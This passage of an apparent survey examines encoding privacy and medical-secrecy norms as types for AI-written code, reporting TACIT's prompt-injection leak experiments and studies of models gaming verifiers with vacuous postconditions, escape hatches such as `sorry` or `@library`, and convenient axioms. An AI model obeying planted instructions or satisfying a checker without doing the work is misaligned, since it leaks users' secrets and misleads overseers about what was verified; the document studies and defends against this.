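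Basin and colleagues also point out a problem similar to the unrestricted `grant`. An enforcer could satisfy a rule that use requires consent by recording a consent whenever the application uses data. Their tools prevent this by listing what the enforcer may do with each kind of event, so it may suppress a use but only observe a consent. A type checker for generated code should have a similar rule that lets code read consents but never create them.

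Run-time enforcement still relies on labels. In the system by Hublet and colleagues, the application declares the purpose of each output, so an advertisement labeled `Service` gets through if Alice has consented to `Service`. The same is true of enforcement at the database. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) describes GDPRuler, which sits between applications and ordinary storage software and filters query results according to the data owners' consents. It doesn't require changes to the storage software, but it compares the consents with the policy that the requesting party declares.

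The main drawback of a runtime enforcer is that it finds mistakes late. If a developer forgets that a report uses data from the trial, PurPL's type checker finds the problem before release, whereas an enforcer leaves a blank in the report the doctor reads. This does no harm if the missing item is an advertisement, but a missing test result might harm a patient.

The two approaches fit together, as TyPAOL shows. A hospital could keep consents in a register that only patients can change, and require evidence from it:

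```
lookup : (u : Person) -> (p : Purpose) -> Maybe (Consent u p)
enroll : (u : Person) -> Weight u -> Consent u Trial ⊸ Receipt
```

The run-time call to `lookup` checks whether Alice has consented. The type of `enroll` ensures that generated code can't skip this check, and because the evidence is linear, the code has to call `lookup` again for the next use. Alice might still withdraw consent between the calls to `lookup` and `enroll`. To rule this out, the register would have to delay changes until `enroll` has finished, as TyPAOL does.

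### Other legal grounds

A type that always requires consent is stricter than the GDPR. Consent is only one of the six grounds for processing in Article 6, and Article 9 has a separate list for sensitive data such as health records. Article 9 permits processing necessary for medical diagnosis if a professional bound by secrecy is responsible, so the hospital may not need Alice's consent to diagnose her. If she withdraws every consent and is later brought in unconscious, the law also permits processing necessary to protect her vital interests, but a program that had revoked all purposes would keep her allergies from the emergency doctor.

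A type can list these legal grounds as alternatives, like the exceptions to medical secrecy. But most of them require the processing to be "necessary", and the program can't establish that. Hublet and colleagues let an application claim a legal ground and record the claim so that the person can object later. They don't check whether the claim is valid, because they hold that this can't be automated.

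Necessity also matters for *data minimisation*, the rule that organisations may process only the data they need for their purpose. Basin and colleagues note that an enforcer can't establish necessity by observing individual runs. A run in which the hospital uses Alice's address doesn't show whether the diagnosis would have been the same without it.

### Free and informed consent

None of these systems checks how Alice came to agree. Article 7 requires a written request for consent to use clear and plain language, but a string of legal jargon has the same type as a clear sentence. A library could define a consent form as a pair of functions, one for giving consent and one for withdrawing it, so that a form without the second wouldn't compile. But a form that lets Alice consent with one click and makes her search through five menus to withdraw would still compile, even though it breaks the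 law.

Whether consent is free seems even harder for a checker to establish, but it can test one part of the question. Article 7(4) requires anyone assessing consent to consider whether a service depends on agreeing to processing that the service doesn't need. Suppose the hospital books appointments only for patients who accept marketing emails. The booking program's results then depend on the marketing choice, so it fails a noninterference test in which that choice is the secret input and the appointment is the public output. An information-flow checker could reject the program. However, the check covers only the software, so it would miss a receptionist pressuring patients to accept. Somebody also has to decide which processing the service needs.

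### Compatible purposes

Article 5(1)(b) forbids further processing only if it is incompatible with the original purposes. The three type systems are stricter because they forbid any purpose that isn't in the set, the consent or the protocol. This difference affects Alice's trial because the GDPR, subject to safeguards, treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. The institute would still need a ground for using health data, which could be Alice's explicit consent or a law on research.

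For other new purposes, an organisation with neither consent nor a suitable law to rely on must consider the factors in Article 6(4). These include the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship between the person and the organisation, the nature of the data, the possible consequences, and any safeguards, such as encryption. A program can record whether data concerns health and whether it is encrypted. Somebody has to judge the other factors, such as what might happen to patients if the hospital used their weights to plan its canteen menus.

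PurPL could include a function that adds a new purpose only if the caller supplies a signed compatibility assessment. Generated code then couldn't extend a purpose by itself, and an auditor could find the person who did. The assessment form could have a field for every factor listed in Article 6(4). But the article introduces its list with "inter alia", so a complete form can still omit the factor that decides the case.

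## Can AI models write useful code under such types?

A type system could enforce every prohibition by rejecting every program, so types are worth having only if an AI model can write programs that compile and do what they are meant to do. The most direct test so far comes from Odersky and colleagues, whose Scala system lets code reach files or the network only through capabilities.

### How the compiler stops a leak

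Their system, TACIT, sits between an AI agent and the computer. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and TACIT runs the ones that compile. The contents of protected files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent's code can't open. The code can only give the wrapper a function to apply to the contents:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
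```

The arrow `->` stands for a *pure* function, which holds no capabilities. Suppose `record` is a classified patient record and `f` is a file the agent may write to:

```
record.map(text => text.length)     // compiles
record.map(text => f.write(text))   // type error
```

The first function only calculates, and its result comes back in a new wrapper. The second uses `f`, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it holds. Since `map` accepts only functions with an empty list, the second line doesn't compile, whether the agent wanted to leak the record, made a mistake or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted.

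The agent can still work with secrets. For example, it can pass a classified report to a second, local language model that the user trusts and get back a classified summary. If the agent prints the summary, the user can read it on a separate channel, but the agent receives only the text `Classified(****)`. The cloud model that runs the agent therefore never receives the contents.

The compiler also limits how long a capability lasts. An agent gets access to a folder only inside a particular block of code. If the block returns a function that still holds the folder's capability, the code doesn't compile.

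### The leak experiment

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read. In another 11 trials, without hidden instructions, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or under a pretext. They ran all 131 trials twice on each model, once with the `Classified` wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

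An agent that did nothing would leak nothing, so they also checked whether the agents completed their tasks.

| Model | No leak, with types | No leak, without | Tasks done, with types | Tasks done, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 (98.5%) | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 (91.6%) | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the types, only the model's own refusal protected the secrets. This protection was less reliable than the overall percentages suggest, because most trials were ordinary tasks containing a hidden instruction that both models usually ignored. When the user asked for the secrets, MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 8 of 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.

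Claude's lower completion rate without types may be an artefact, because it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

Even with a true leak rate of about 2%, 131 trials could pass without a leak. The argument about pure functions is stronger evidence because it covers every program the agent could submit. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet for the complete "safe mode" in which TACIT compiles the agents' code, so the trials are useful for testing the parts without a proof.

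On AgentDojo, a more general benchmark for attacks of this kind, TACIT blocked all the attacks except one.

### Does typed code make agents less capable?

A second experiment compared agents that wrote typed Scala with agents that called tools in the usual way. It used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

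| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Retail | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Retail | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |

Typed code solved five fewer problems on SWE-bench Lite but did slightly better every time on τ²-bench. Odersky and colleagues attribute the improvement to structured results and helpful compiler errors. But their agents also wrote whole programs instead of single tool calls, so the types may not be the reason for it.

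Compile errors were rare. Agents had to retry between 0.32% and 7.93% of their programs on τ²-bench, depending on the model and domain, and they usually succeeded after one or two more attempts. The compiler takes less than a second per program, so most of the time for a retry is spent by the model writing a new version.

These results are encouraging, since the capability-tracking features of Scala are experimental and rarely appear in training data. However, the types on τ²-bench demanded little:

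```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

This type doesn't include the airline's rules about which bookings a customer may cancel. The experiment shows that models can write in the language, but not that they can produce the evidence that a type like `MayDisclose r p` requires.

TACIT also explicitly excludes three problems from its goals. It doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are correct, so an agent could keep a patient's weight secret and still calculate the wrong dose from it. It doesn't close side channels such as timing. And once an agent starts an external command, the Scala compiler no longer controls what that command does. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) as a second line of defence.

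### Earlier models and stricter checkers

Models did much worse in an earlier test with a checker that demands proofs. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) tested six open models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, on Stainless, a verifier for a restricted part of Scala. None of the models could consistently write code that compiled, even for easy tasks: calculating a Fibonacci number, calculating a factorial, and checking whether one list is part of another. They made syntax errors and used ordinary Scala functions that Stainless doesn't support, such as `println`. Sternfeld and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little Stainless code.

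AI models had more success with ordinary Scala types. In one method, one copy of a model writes a program, a second lists its weaknesses, and a third rewrites it with types that prevent them. For a function that averages people's ages, the first version accepted negative numbers. The final version accepted only values of a new type, `ValidAge`, which the program can build only from numbers between 0 and 120. With this method, the model Qwen2.5-Coder passed all the checks for invalid inputs, while CodeLlama failed several. The test covered only a few small tasks, and people judged the results.

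Another approach enforces the types while the model is still writing. A language model produces code in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, check each token before they add it to the program. If no continuation could make the program well typed, they set the token's probability to zero and draw again. One of their examples is this unfinished line of TypeScript:

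```
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Here `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs text. CodeLlama continued with `, 10)`, which would have been a type error. An ordinary type checker would report the error only once the program was complete. The new method searches for operations that produce text from a number, such as `.toString()`, and allows only continuations that use them. CodeLlama then chose `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

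Across six open models, this reduced compile errors by 75.3% on one benchmark of short programming tasks and by 52.1% on another. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% when the models wrote new programs, but by 37% when they repaired code that didn't compile. Generation took roughly 40% to 50% longer. Some programs still failed to compile because the model, steered away from its most likely output, kept adding to an expression until it ran out of time.

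One repair shows why the two gains differ. DeepSeek Coder wrote a function to find the largest divisor of a number, but on some inputs it ended without returning anything. The method forced the model to add a statement, and it added `return 1`. That was a sensible answer, but `return 2` would also have satisfied the type.

Extending this method to norms would be difficult because the method has to determine whether an unfinished expression can still become a value of the required type, and no algorithm can always do that for dependent types. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, raises a related problem for security rules. If the first half of a program hasn't cleaned up untrusted input, the second half still might, so it is too early to reject the program. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which generate a whole program at once, so that hard constraints can apply to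 all of it.

### Proof ability in late 2026

Models have since become far better at writing proofs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several leading experts on formal proof, calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally."

The clearest measure comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. In terms of propositions as types, Alpöge and Claude showed that a very difficult type is inhabited.

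The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained an expert-checked statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again written with Claude. This version also passed every check.

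Other projects are of similar size. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a library of about 16 million lines that covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

Proofs about software have improved just as quickly. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a system called EasyProver around an Anthropic model, Fable-5, without training the model further. An agent splits a proof into parts and passes them to other agents, which can do the same, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300. Each task is a statement that the system must prove or refute:

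- **VERINA**, a set of small programs with specifications: 189 of 189 tasks. The best result in the 2025 paper that introduced VERINA was 4.9%.
- **AlgoVeri**, which covers classical algorithms: 77 of 77.
- **NTP4VC**, a set of verification conditions from industrial software: 597 of 600. General language models had previously proved at most 1.67%.

Nine of the NTP4VC results were refutations, which are valuable too, because they show that a statement somebody wanted to rely on is false.

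Ganguly and colleagues made a harder benchmark because these had become too easy. A model wrote programs in Rust, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). It did best on statements about edge cases (84.1%) and worst on explicit contracts (31.0%), which are probably closest to what a norm requires.

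Real code is harder because its numbers have a maximum size, its loops change data as they run, and some operations can fail. In the acetaminophen example, `15 * w` could exceed the largest 32-bit integer, so a proof that the calculation never fails would need an upper limit on the weight, even though no patient is heavy enough to cause an overflow.

Progress with Dafny, a language whose verifier uses an SMT solver, began earlier. In one benchmark, models have to restore the hints that the verifier needs to accept a program. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model solved about 89% of the tasks and that about 96% were solved by at least one model. But the benchmark supplies both the program and its specification, so it doesn't test whether models can write either.

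### Fixing real software

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems in large Python projects. Verifying a whole project is impractical, so the proofs covered only the new code. Axioms described the existing functions that this code called, and the researchers tested those axioms against the real functions with random inputs.

Without help, the model's repairs passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. After another model searched for inputs on which these repairs behaved differently from the correct ones, only 58.2% of the problems still had a repair with no known difference. This supports the case for proofs, since code that was probably wrong had passed the tests for more than a quarter of the problems.

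When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification, an average of 95.1% of the repairs passed the tests. The average was 94.2% when the code also had to pass the verifier and match the repair. Part of the improvement came from the specification revealing which functions needed to change, but the pass rate was 6.9 percentage points higher with the specification than with that information alone. When the model wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit.

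For norms, this favours a division of labour in which people supply the types and a model supplies the code and the proofs.

### What cheaper proofs change

Rich types require proofs, and until recently people had to write them by hand, as they did for RHTT. That was a good reason to avoid rich types, so designers chose simpler ones that a solver could check automatically, even though those types could express fewer norms.

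That reason is now much weaker. If a dose limit depends on both the drug and the patient's weight, a programmer can multiply the two unknown numbers even if the solver's logic excludes it. A hospital could also require a proof that two exceptions to medical confidentiality never apply together, and have a model search for either the proof or a case where both apply. A small program can check the result without anyone having to read it.

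Checking a very large proof still takes powerful hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Proofs about a hospital's software should be much smaller, but the hospital will need new ones whenever the code changes.

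Better provers still can't supply facts from outside the program, such as whether a doctor treats a patient. A model that can't prove such a fact may assume it instead.

### Satisfying the checker and nothing else

A model can pass the checker without doing what people wanted, most simply by writing code whose types require almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny programs that a tool translates into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for a set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, the part of a Dafny specification that describes the result. Dafny had verified that these programs were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the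 specification.

The model probably copied the example in its instructions, which had no postcondition either, so it wasn't necessarily cheating. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. Still, the 99.1% figure alone would badly mislead a reader about these programs.

A postcondition can also be too weak. Simplified, one of their examples is a function that should return the largest number in a list:

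```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{ r := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts this code, although it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The acetaminophen function that always returns 0 passes its checker for the same reason.

A model can also pass by switching the checker off. Most verification languages have an escape hatch for experts, such as Lean's `sorry` or Dafny's `{:verify false}` attribute, which exempts a piece of code from verification. In one of the Stainless tests by Sternfeld and colleagues, a model avoided verification by adding the annotation `@library`.

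A model can also add an assumption, such as an axiom that every company may receive every record. Code that sends records to an advertiser then compiles. The unrestricted `grant` in PurPL has a similar effect. Training could make such tricks more common if it rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its code.

Banning the unsafe features deals with much of this. TACIT's safe mode excludes type casts, reflection and other features that would let code use a capability without the capability appearing in the type. It also excludes library functions that use these features, unless a programmer has marked the functions as safe, which adds them to the trusted base.

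For EasyProver, Ganguly and colleagues freeze the file up to the end of the statement, so an agent can change only the proof. They then reject any proof that contains `sorry` or uses an axiom that isn't on an approved list. Lean recently had a soundness bug, so for the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that have been proved never to accept a false theorem. They ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

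These bans have to be automatic. Livshits argues that people who generate code with AI tend to accept every change, so a person who must approve each specification or resolve each failure becomes the least reliable part of the process. A hospital's system should therefore reject a new axiom instead of asking a busy programmer to approve it.

But bans can't stop trivial code, because `r := 0` uses no unsafe feature. Vempaty and colleagues added a quick check to their system to ensure that at least one postcondition refers to a definition in the specification. In an internal audit before they added it, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed this check. The check is easy to pass, though, because the postcondition can refer to a definition that is true of everything.

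Even with the check in place, some verified programs failed hidden tests. On one set of Rust tasks, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced fully verified programs, and 11.5% of those programs failed. On another set, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced fully verified programs, and 14.8% of those failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in translation or in the tests could also have contributed.

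Trivial code is a particular danger when types encode prohibitions, because a program that does nothing usually complies with them. For example, a disclosure function that refuses every paramedic never breaks medical secrecy. To rule out such code, the types must also express what the program is required to do for people, as the result type of `read` did by leaving no option to refuse. If that is too hard to express in types, the hospital needs ordinary tests to check that the program still does its job.

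## How can anyone tell that the type says what the norm says?

If models write the code and the proofs, people's main remaining job is to get the types right. A wrong type is harder to notice than wrong code, because every program that compiles under it comes with a proof. A norm can lose its meaning when somebody puts it into words or turns those words into a type, and when the program takes in facts from outside. The type checker starts from the finished type and the supplied evidence, so it detects none of these mistakes.

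### From the norm to the database

A hospital may have a rule that only the treating doctor may read a patient's record. The rule is presumably meant to keep a patient's secrets among the people who need them for her care, but the word "treating" leaves many cases open. Alice has a named consultant, but another doctor covers her ward at night and a radiologist reads her scan without meeting her. The hospital could define a treating doctor as one whose name is on the patient's care list for the current admission. This definition is precise, but it excludes the night doctor. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the hospital wants to protect, which no program can work out from the wording of the rule.

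The gap between the written rule and the type is easier to overlook:

```
data Treats : Doctor -> Record -> Type where
  listed : (d : Doctor) -> (r : Record)
        -> onList d (patient r) = True -> Treats d r

read   : (d : Doctor) -> (r : Record) -> Treats d r -> Text
export : Record -> Text
```

If `onList` searches all of Alice's admissions, the type of `read` still allows a doctor who treated her in 2019 to read her record. The norm's "only" also applies to every function that can reveal a record, but this type restricts just `read`, so a billing program can call `export` and print everything.

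The records behind a type can also be wrong. If a clerk forgets to update the care list after a handover, the program has valid evidence for something untrue. No postulate can fix that, but the hospital can estimate the error rate by comparing a sample of entries with the doctors actually looking after those patients. This estimate is weaker than a proof but much more useful than an unexamined postulate.

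### Tests in place of the user

Lahiri calls validation the central bottleneck for reliable generated code, because only the user can judge a specification. Software testers would call the user the *oracle*, the source of right answers. Lahiri proposes aids meant to get as much as possible out of a little of the user's time.

One aid is to test a specification before there is any code. A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Starting from some inputs with their right outputs, a tool checks that the specification accepts every pair. It then alters the outputs and counts how many of the wrong pairs the specification rejects. For the record rule, the pairs would be cases with verdicts:

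| Who opens Alice's record | Right answer | The library's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant on her current care list | Allow | Allow |
| The night doctor, called to her bed | Allow | Refuse |
| A doctor from her 2019 admission | Refuse | Allow |
| A billing clerk, using `export` | Refuse | Allow |

The night doctor's case exposes a fault in the written rule, and the other two failures come from mistakes in the code. This testing wouldn't reveal a wrong entry in the care list, because the tester supplies the facts.

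Such tests can find mistakes that experts miss. GPT-4 had written a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists share, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Its main condition was:

```
for all x:  x in result  ==>  x in a && x in b
```

An empty result satisfies this specification whatever the lists contain, so the arrow should have been `<==>` ("exactly when"). Lahiri reports that the automated check also found other specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled. The record rule needs `<==>` too, because a treating doctor must be able to read the record.

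It also helps to ask the user about cases where plausible programs behave differently. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of generated code that they correctly judged rose from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less demanding.

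The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method seems well suited to norms. A ward manager who can't read a type can still say whether a doctor who discharged Alice yesterday may open her record today. However, if all the candidates share a misreading, they agree on the cases it affects, and the manager is never asked about them.

Models that write specifications need such checks. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports that, for a task in which paired numbers must have no common factor except 1, gpt5.3-codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a study of 110 Dafny programs, ordinary tests exposed wrong postconditions that the verifier had accepted, but four specifications still had faults in edge cases. The researchers then added statements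 that the verifier should reject, and treated any it accepted as an error. With that feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four specifications.

A model can also write the wrong specification because it has seen faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs along with the requirements. The models wrote a syntactically valid specification that was consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of these programs. When a specification wrongly let a faulty program pass, it was usually because the program had misled the model. A hospital should therefore have the type written from the norm, before any code exists.

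### When people encode the same statute

People disagree too, even those with legal training. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to turn parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code. The assistants used Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic, in which a coder defines terms, called atoms, and then combines them into if-then rules.

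In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as the one for research or study. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key atoms, then worked alone on three other sections. They had up to 7.5 hours to code each week. Witt and colleagues compared each pair of coders by dividing the number of items the two had in common by the average number they had written. They did this for the original files and again after cleaning up differences in spelling, tense and structure.

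| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is in the similarity of atoms, although the paper's introduction presents it as a rise in the similarity of the encoded rules. Agreement on the rules themselves was much lower, and well over half of them differed even after a shared vocabulary and a clean-up.

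These figures measure wording more than meaning. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and the comparison counts the two versions as different. The coders encoded different sections each week, so the meeting may not explain all of the improvement, and there were only three of them. But some of the differences do concern the law, even though all the versions were acceptable Turnip. One coder used a single atom for "research or study", although an Australian court has considered the two separately. The Act also lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations and the third as plain facts.

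Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian financial statute, note that people long regarded encoding legislation as literal translation, a view researchers now question. *Explainability by design* (2025) has coders test their rules against scenarios, which compares encodings by results instead of wording.

Types allow a stricter comparison. If two teams separately write `TreatsA` and `TreatsB`, a model can search for these functions:

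```
to   : TreatsA d r -> TreatsB d r
from : TreatsB d r -> TreatsA d r
```

If both proofs exist, the teams agree about who counts as treating, although they may have made the same mistake. If not, the model can look for a doctor and a record on which the types differ, and the hospital can decide which type is right in that case. Now that proofs take little effort to produce, this check mostly takes up the second team's time.

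Sometimes both teams are right, because the sentence is ambiguous. "A doctor must review every record" can mean that one doctor reviews them all or that different doctors can review different records. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. Its tool derives possible readings with a hand-built grammar of English, and a solver then checks whether a model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the tool can't fully analyse the sentence, it abstains. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations for reasoning problems, every answer that passed the filter was correct. But the tool certifies only that a reading is legitimate, so somebody still has to choose the one the hospital means.

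### Policies that a model translates

Most hospitals don't have two teams who can write dependent types, so they would probably ask a model to translate their policies. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (Haque and Singh, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 sometimes turned a contract's "may" into a commitment. Models have improved since, and *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found that several translate single sentences into logic well. A policy is harder to translate because its sentences depend on each other. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a translator may omit a clause, add a rule or misrepresent a condition. Among other remedies, it proposes checking that every requirement has at least one formal rule. This check would catch a missing rule about night doctors, but it wouldn't detect an incorrect one.

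*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. A user describes a policy in ordinary language, and a model writes a Python function that allows or denies actions, along with the conditions the function must satisfy. The model then lists ambiguities for the user to resolve. After automatic tests, the verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. Once running, the function checks each action an AI agent proposes.

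On a benchmark about access to intensive-care databases, VeriGuard made the right decision every time. The benchmark specifies which roles may see which data, so it doesn't test whether the system can decide who counts as a treating doctor. On a second benchmark, VeriGuard stopped every attack, but Miculicich and colleagues report that it already did so before they added formal verification. A simpler safeguard, which just asked a model whether an action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, although agents usually completed fewer tasks with it. The results are good, but they don't show that the proofs were responsible.

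Two features of the design weaken the guarantee. If no user is available, a model resolves the ambiguities in place of the oracle by choosing the most plausible interpretation. In the experiments, a model also extracted the facts from the agent's text. If the text claims that the user is Alice's doctor, the verified function may receive that claim as a fact. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that whether the verification is sound depends on users checking that the conditions match their intent.

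*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes the much bolder claim that its Lean-Agent Protocol, a design for banks and trading firms, would provide "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" within microseconds. Compliance officers write rules in English, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, translates them into Lean. When an AI agent proposes a trade, a program turns the proposal into the statement that this trade satisfies the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean accepts a proof of that statement.

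One of the paper's sample rules forbids trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. A natural translation is:

```
permit : (t : Trade) -> 10 * value t <= capital -> Permit t
```

Suppose the firm starts the day with $10 million and `capital` holds that figure. An agent can then spend it all in ten trades of $1 million, each with a correct proof. If the compliance officer meant that the day's trades together must stay within 10%, the second trade broke the rule, but Lean still accepts it because it checks only that each trade satisfies the translation.

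Rashie wants to satisfy the US Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to block orders above "appropriate" limits. Lean can compare an order with a limit, but somebody still has to decide whether the limit is appropriate.

Rashie partly concedes this, describing Aristotle's output as correct relative to the formalised statement and calling the translation layer the system's main vulnerability. An attacker who gets the model to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one obtains a valid proof. Rashie suggests a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, and a sandbox for the code. The table should help, but the sandbox can't stop a wrongly approved trade, because it leaves through the official gateway.

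The paper reports no experiments of its own, and its figure of five microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of a different system. Its most useful proposal is the first phase of deployment, in which Lean's verdicts have no effect and the firm compares them with the decisions of human reviewers. This comparison would measure how often the translation is wrong, and the claim of certainty has no support until someone has done it.

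### Policies that approve everything

A translation can also fail so badly that it permits every action. Suppose the hospital repairs its rule by adding that the doctor on night duty counts as treating every patient. Another part of the policy says that each patient has one treating doctor:

```
postulate
  nightDuty : OnCall d -> Treats d r
  oneDoctor : Treats d r -> Treats e r -> d = e

fromList : Treats Lee alice
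fromRota : OnCall Patel

clash : Lee = Patel
clash = oneDoctor fromList (nightDuty fromRota)
```

Lee and Patel are different people, so code can turn `clash` into a value of `Empty`. From that value it can produce evidence for anything, as with the postulates about Jones and his neighbours. Contradictory rules would likewise make every trade provable in Rashie's protocol. Rashie uses Aristotle to repair inconsistencies until the rules compile, but Lean compiles contradictory axioms without an error.

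The two postulates do not conflict on nights when Lee is on duty. A consistency check therefore has to include realistic facts as well as the rules. A model finder can do this by searching for a situation in which all the facts and rules hold. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, used one to confirm that their encodings of sample provisions were consistent. A failed search is harder to interpret. For one logic they tried, the finder found no model, presumably because all the models are infinite.

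Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, examine the proof instead. They replace the statement it is supposed to prove with an arbitrary one and check whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof doesn't depend on the original statement, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. A proof that uses `clash` fails this check, while `fromList` passes. The check covers only the proofs it is run on, so it misses any contradiction that no program has exploited yet.

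They added it after *back-translation* failed to catch contradictory assumptions in a mathematical statement. In back-translation, one model puts a formal statement into plain English and another compares the result with the original. An error in the first translation can also survive the translation back, as Clark and Katz point out.

Mei and Douglas combine their check with numerical tests and review by models. On three sets of mathematical statements, between 1.9% and 9.2% of the statements they accepted were wrong, compared with 4.4% to 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. Their method also raised many false alarms, and on one set it flagged 45.1% of the correct statements. False alarms would mean extra human review of good types, but that seems worthwhile when a type will protect patients' records for years.

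A vacuous specification needs different checks because it contains no contradiction. Imagine that a programmer writes a placeholder while the staff database is under repair:

```
onList d p = True
```

With the placeholder, every doctor treats every patient. The types are consistent, and the proofs use their goals. The quick check by Vempaty and colleagues, which looks for a reference to a defined condition, would also find one. A case that should fail, such as the doctor from 2019, exposes the placeholder. Vempaty and colleagues recommend Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a runnable test and tries it on both right and wrong outputs.

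Another method checks whether a specification is too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts the empty specification `ensures true`. To measure a specification's strength, a tool makes small changes to the program and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail verification. A specification that rejects none of them is worthless. The same method works for types that carry norms. In Fuchs's video service, a mutant that requested a PG-13 film with evidence about a cartoon would have compiled, which would have revealed that the evidence didn't mention the film.

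### Who should sign off

All these checks still need someone with the authority to say which answer is right. When the norm comes from a statute, people disagree about whether code should have any official role.

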